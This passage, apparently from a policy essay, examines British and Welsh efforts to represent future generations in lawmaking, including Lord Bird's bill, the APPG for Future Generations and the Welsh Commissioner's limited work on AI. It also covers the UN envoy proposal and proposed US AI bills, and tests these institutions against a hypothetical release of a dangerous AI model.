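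The opponents were all Conservatives. Lord Moylan called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic" and argued that earlier generations had built sewers and railways without any such law. Lord Flight thought that people could rarely plan for the biggest events, such as the pandemic. Lord Lilley objected to binding future parliaments, and to making poor people pay now for the benefit of descendants who would be much richer. That last argument has force against sacrificing present income for future income, but much less against preventing a catastrophe, which could leave those descendants poorer or prevent them from existing.

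Lord True refused government support again. He said that a commission with enforcement powers might "embed a particular view of the future", when it was Parliament's job to reconcile different views. He added that departments might stop thinking about the long term themselves if a commission did it for them. The powers that Lord Thomas admired were therefore among the government's reasons for refusing, and the redraft had not addressed that objection.

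Lord True said in 2020 that the government must examine the Welsh example. In 2021 he expected peers to examine it at committee stage, but nobody proposed an amendment, and in November the Lords dispensed with that stage. The bill passed the Lords on 4 February 2022 without that examination.

Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* lists a Commons second reading for 6 May 2022, but the bill lapsed when the session ended. Fell's own bill had also failed to become law. Bird reintroduced the text on 8 July 2022, but it did not progress beyond that first formal stage.

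### What the group achieved

The APPG published assessments of its own work. In 2019–20 it reported costs of £38,000 and growth from 23 members to more than 75. Over the 13 months to June 2021, it reported spending £63,500 and growing from 80 members to 108, of whom 29 were Conservatives and 38 Labour. It met 59 per cent of its targets, against a goal of 80 per cent. One target it missed was publishing an inquiry into long-term policymaking in early 2021.

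Brian and Hilton nevertheless credit the group with one major policy success for every £35,000 spent. They count three successes: a Lords committee on risk, a promise of legislation in Scotland, and a government review of how it assesses risks.

The Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning was a one-year special inquiry. It was much more modest than the permanent joint committee in Bird's bill, but it dealt directly with the group's concern about catastrophe, and peers could set it up without an Act of Parliament. Brian and Hilton say the APPG's work led to its creation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says only that the group supported Lord Rees in calling for it, in a recommendation to donors titled *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

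The weaker claim is more plausible. Rees had belonged to the APPG since its launch and was already arguing in March 2020 for a longer view of national risks. The pandemic then gave peers a reason to take the subject seriously. The APPG may well have helped him make the case, but neither account contains evidence that the committee would not have existed without it.

The group's claim to have influenced policy is stronger in Scotland, though the results there were weaker. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and vice-chair of the group, worked with its staff on a resolution for a future generations bill. The staff introduced her to Sophie Howe and brought in charities to support the idea. The SNP conference passed the resolution in November 2020, and the party's next manifesto promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill. Brian and Hilton gave the group 95 per cent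 of the credit for this promise, before Scotland had a law or a commissioner.

The group's best evidence of influence concerns the government's review of risk assessment. Hilton and Baylon had written a paper on the subject, and in March 2021 the government publicly committed to a review. The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the wider defence and security review that contained the commitment. But Brian and Hilton accept that there was "a decent chance" the risk assessment review would have happened anyway, since officials may already have been planning it.

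The staff roughly estimated that they spent a quarter of their time in 2020–21 on the campaign for Bird's bill and an eighth on the paper on risk. Their report advised the group to focus less on the bill and to seek smaller changes in the same direction. In their experience, officials and peers were more willing to improve how the state handles risk than to create a new guardian for future people.

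Founders Pledge recommended the APPG because of this record, but mostly repeated the group's achievements without testing them. It also described the group's plans for more funding, which included research and events on large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots), the cybersecurity of AI systems, and autonomous weapons. The group also hoped parties would include the recommendations from its delayed inquiry in their manifestos before the 2024 election.

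### Since the 2024 election

It is unclear whether the APPG still exists. Such groups must register again after a general election, and no registration has been found since the July 2024 election. According to *About the Secretariat*, an undated page on the group's website, its staff come from the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank run by Hilton and Baylon.

The change of government in 2024 did not revive the bill either. Labour had promised a future generations law in its 2019 manifesto but has not passed one since returning to power. In May 2025 the Fairness Foundation, a charity concerned with inequality, called for a UK commissioner and a national dialogue on the future. Its chief executive, Will Snell, wrote in Big Issue's *The UK government must learn from Wales* that the commissioner should advise the government, assess the long-term effects of policies and promote fairness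 between generations. There is no known government commitment to either proposal.

The foundation's case rests on inequality, public services and the cost of neglecting them, so it is closer to Bird's original campaign than to the APPG's work on catastrophe. In the foundation's report, *How and why UK politics must embrace long-termism*, Sangha presents Wales as an inspiring example and lists a 21 per cent fall in emissions from household consumption among the Act's successes. But that fall took place between 2001 and 2019, and the Act came into force only in 2016.

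## Representing future people in decisions about AI

The Cambridge study proposed that offices for future generations cover risks from technology, and the APPG later planned work on AI. The Welsh commissioner, Derek Walker, made AI a focus area of *Cymru Can*, his strategy for 2023 to 2030, but his office has treated it mainly as a matter of public services, skills and fairness.

### What the Welsh office says about AI

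According to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), the strategy aims for AI to improve services such as healthcare, transport and education, and for public bodies to adopt it in ways that support human rights and fairness. The obstacles listed are shortages of skills, infrastructure and data.

Walker and Ellis devote one slide of their January 2024 presentation, *Futureproof Policymaking*, to AI and digital technology. They say AI could add capacity to the health system, help with the climate emergency and make public services more efficient, and the slide's only warning is about possible harm to the cultural sector. Another slide quotes a UN principle that present generations can cause "significant and irreversible damage" to later ones, and that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing it. Researchers worried about AI catastrophe make much the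 same argument, but Walker and Ellis do not apply the principle to AI.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* found the Welsh public sector unprepared for both the benefits and the risks of AI. The risks it names are loss of privacy, carbon emissions from data centres, and discrimination against disabled people and ethnic minorities. No public body had included AI in its well-being objectives. The Commissioner, Derek Walker, recommended that the Welsh Government set up a commission to examine AI's impact on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure. Neither the finding nor the recommendation mentions catastrophic or existential risk.

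In February 2026 a member of the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) asked what the office had done about AI. Heledd Morgan, one of Walker's directors, replied that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because the office had limited capacity. She said public bodies had been keener to work on food and others were already working on AI, so her team had mostly brought people together and advised on guidance. She also said the government had met the office's request for a dedicated resource by creating an Office for Artificial Intelligence.

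Ministers formally replied a month later in the Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026). They marked the proposed commission "not applicable" because they already had an advisory group on AI and had helped to write ethical guidelines for public bodies. In July 2026 Walker said he would ask the government elected in May for an updated response by 1 November.

The office's advice to that new government says little about AI. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* briefing on the 2015 Act mentions AI once, as a focus area. The *Cymru Can* briefing on culture (2026) does not mention it, although the 2024 warning was about culture. Neither briefing discusses catastrophic risk. Walker's summary of his latest annual report, *A year of impact powering change*, does not mention AI either.

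Part of the reason may be how the office chooses its priorities. Walker told the Senedd committee that he had based his five missions on the national indicators, other data and what people in Wales had said mattered most. This is a sensible way to find problems such as low pay or polluted rivers, but it works poorly for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, because they do not appear in the statistics and few members of the public will raise them.

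Welsh ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each Senedd election, and the Commissioner's staff help to prepare it. The next edition could cover extreme risks from AI without any change in the law.

### The UN declaration and the missing envoy

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales claims more influence abroad. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The commissioner's *Wales celebrates landmark moment as the UN Adopts Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) says that the Welsh law inspired the declaration. The commissioner also says that Wales inspired the UN's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations.

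The UN has partly confirmed the second claim. Jayathma Wickramanayake, then the UN's youth envoy, told Business News Wales that progress in "some countries around the world, including Wales" had inspired the idea, which makes Wales one influence among several. Her statement concerns the envoy and does not show that the Welsh law shaped the text of the declaration.

The declaration's support for an envoy was weak. Member states only agreed to "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, although Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reported that the declaration recommended an appointment. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) reported that the UN announced in October 2024 that the Secretary-General would appoint someone. By the following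 summer, officials had completed terms of reference and a budget for use "when relevant". *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) found that the post was still empty in August 2026. The Secretary-General's office has meanwhile been organising a network of staff across UN bodies to encourage long-term thinking.

A UN envoy would have less authority than the Welsh Commissioner. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures, summarises the envoy's terms of reference. The envoy would help governments apply the declaration, connect it to negotiations on global problems and promote it inside the UN. Philanthropists would pay for the post. The summary includes no power to investigate or to demand a written response. It also does not mention AI, which the same summit dealt with mainly in a separate annex, the Global Digital Compact.

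In *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, Wilson and Ware connect the envoy to a larger effort to create more, and more powerful, commissioners and ombudspersons for future generations at every level of government. They list "technological disruption" among the reasons, along with conflict, climate change and resource depletion.

### Few proposals deal with AI directly

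Proposals to represent future people specifically in decisions about AI are hard to find. There appears to be no detailed plan from 2025 or 2026 for an AI commissioner, ombudsperson or citizens' assembly to represent future generations. The closest proposals are general schemes that would cover AI among other issues.

In *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, proposes a Committee for the Future that could examine any bill or policy, publish advice on draft laws, promote amendments and hold inquiries into emerging risks. Citizens chosen by lot might also take part. The paper lists "technological disruption" among the subjects that existing committees handle badly, and says that parliaments in Chile, Uruguay and Kenya are already studying the implications of AI in this way. It does not propose any new power over AI companies.

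The posterity impact statements proposed by John and MacAskill would also affect AI only indirectly. They would be required for bills, such as one on licensing AI models, but not for a company's decision to release a model. Private decisions may have the longest-lasting effects in AI, and institutions designed to make governments think ahead have no direct control over them.

### A dangerous model

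Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model in a month. Leaked test results suggest that the model could help a small group make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The company is based outside Wales but runs some of its computers in a data centre near Newport. An official with the Welsh Commissioner's powers reads about the leak and wants to stop the release.

The Commissioner would first need to know whether the leak was accurate. The office can require information from public bodies, but it could only ask the company for its test results, and the company could refuse. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a Senedd briefing, describes duties that fall on public bodies. Businesses that follow the Act's goals mostly do so voluntarily. The office also has no known team that could test the model.

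The Welsh Government probably could not ban the release of a dangerous AI model. The Government of Wales Act 2006 reserves national security, product safety, consumer protection and internet services to the UK Parliament. AI is not listed as a separate reserved matter, but such a ban would almost certainly fall under one or more of these. Welsh Ministers could write to their counterparts in London, and the Commissioner could urge them to do so, but UK ministers have no duty under the 2015 Act to reply.

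Public bodies in Wales do control what they buy. The Commissioner could advise health boards and councils not to use the model and encourage them to prepare for a pandemic. This might protect some patients' data or improve local emergency plans, but it would not affect customers elsewhere or stop someone who wanted to make a virus from getting the model another way.

A Commissioner would have more leverage over the data centre, because planning is largely devolved and the Act covers the councils that decide most applications. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* lists planned developments in Cardiff, Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey with a combined capacity of more than 1,400 megawatts. A Commissioner could ask whether a council had considered the long-term effects of a new site. But the centre in this example is already running, and the company could move the work to another country.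 The Commissioner might also face opposition from the Welsh and UK governments. The Welsh Government's *AI plan for Wales integrated impact assessment* welcomes the UK's two "AI Growth Zones" in Wales, one of which could bring £10 billion of investment.

That leaves a formal review under section 20, perhaps of the Welsh Government's support for AI companies. The Act sets no deadline for a review, and even with more money, Walker hoped to run only one every six months. By the time he published any recommendations, the model would have been on sale for months. The government could then decline them as long as it gave reasons.

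Lord Bird's UK bill would have removed only some of these obstacles. Its commission could have taken legal action against a minister who ignored the danger, but it would have had no authority over the company either.

### The American bills

Recent proposals in the US Congress focus on AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three, none of which had become law by then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the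 government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would rightly require the company in the example to convince a regulator before the release, and the regulator could refuse. The Welsh system neither gives a regulator this power nor requires a decision before release. The bill would not guarantee a good decision, since evaluators might miss the danger or officials might give in to industry pressure.

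Transformer's account of the three bills mentions no commissioner, committee or other representative for future people. This may not matter much in the virus example, because a regulator who blocks the AI model to protect living Americans also protects their descendants.

### If the danger is close

The same point supports a broader objection, that a spokesperson for the unborn would add little to decisions about AI. Some people who worry about AI expect the greatest dangers within years. If they are right, most of the people at risk are already alive, can vote and have good reason to want protection. The UK has about 69 million people, so a rule that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by one in a thousand would save about 69,000 living people on average. A government that valued only its present citizens should be willing to pay a great deal for such a rule. On this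 view, governments that neglect AI risk are failing their own voters, and time spent creating a spokesperson might even delay the regulator that everyone needs.

The objection is strong where a disaster would be sudden and deadly, but it does not settle how much caution is enough. Living people also stand to gain from faster progress, and someone with an incurable disease might reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe in return for an earlier cure. A five-year delay would matter little to people born in 2200, but a catastrophe could prevent them from ever living or leave them a ruined world. A regulator that counts only the living could therefore weigh their interests correctly and still approve an AI model that future people would have good reason to oppose.

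The gap is wider for lasting harms that kill few people at first. AI might help a small group take power and keep it, or might lead a society to hand over decisions it could never take back. The first generation would suffer only a small part of the harm, and some of its members would benefit. Future people are also easier to speak for in these cases than on most questions. Nobody knows what they will value, but they would presumably want to be able to change course.

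This reply justifies counting lasting harm, but a government could do that without a commissioner. Congress could, for instance, tell the new regulator to consider irreversible effects on later generations when it decides whether a model is dangerous. A separate representative would be useful if the regulator neglected that instruction, because they would have the job of pointing it out. To do this well, they would need access to the evidence about a model before its release, staff who understood it, and an explicit duty to consider extreme risks. The duty would need to be explicit because the Welsh office, which has a general duty to future generations, chose to focus on food.
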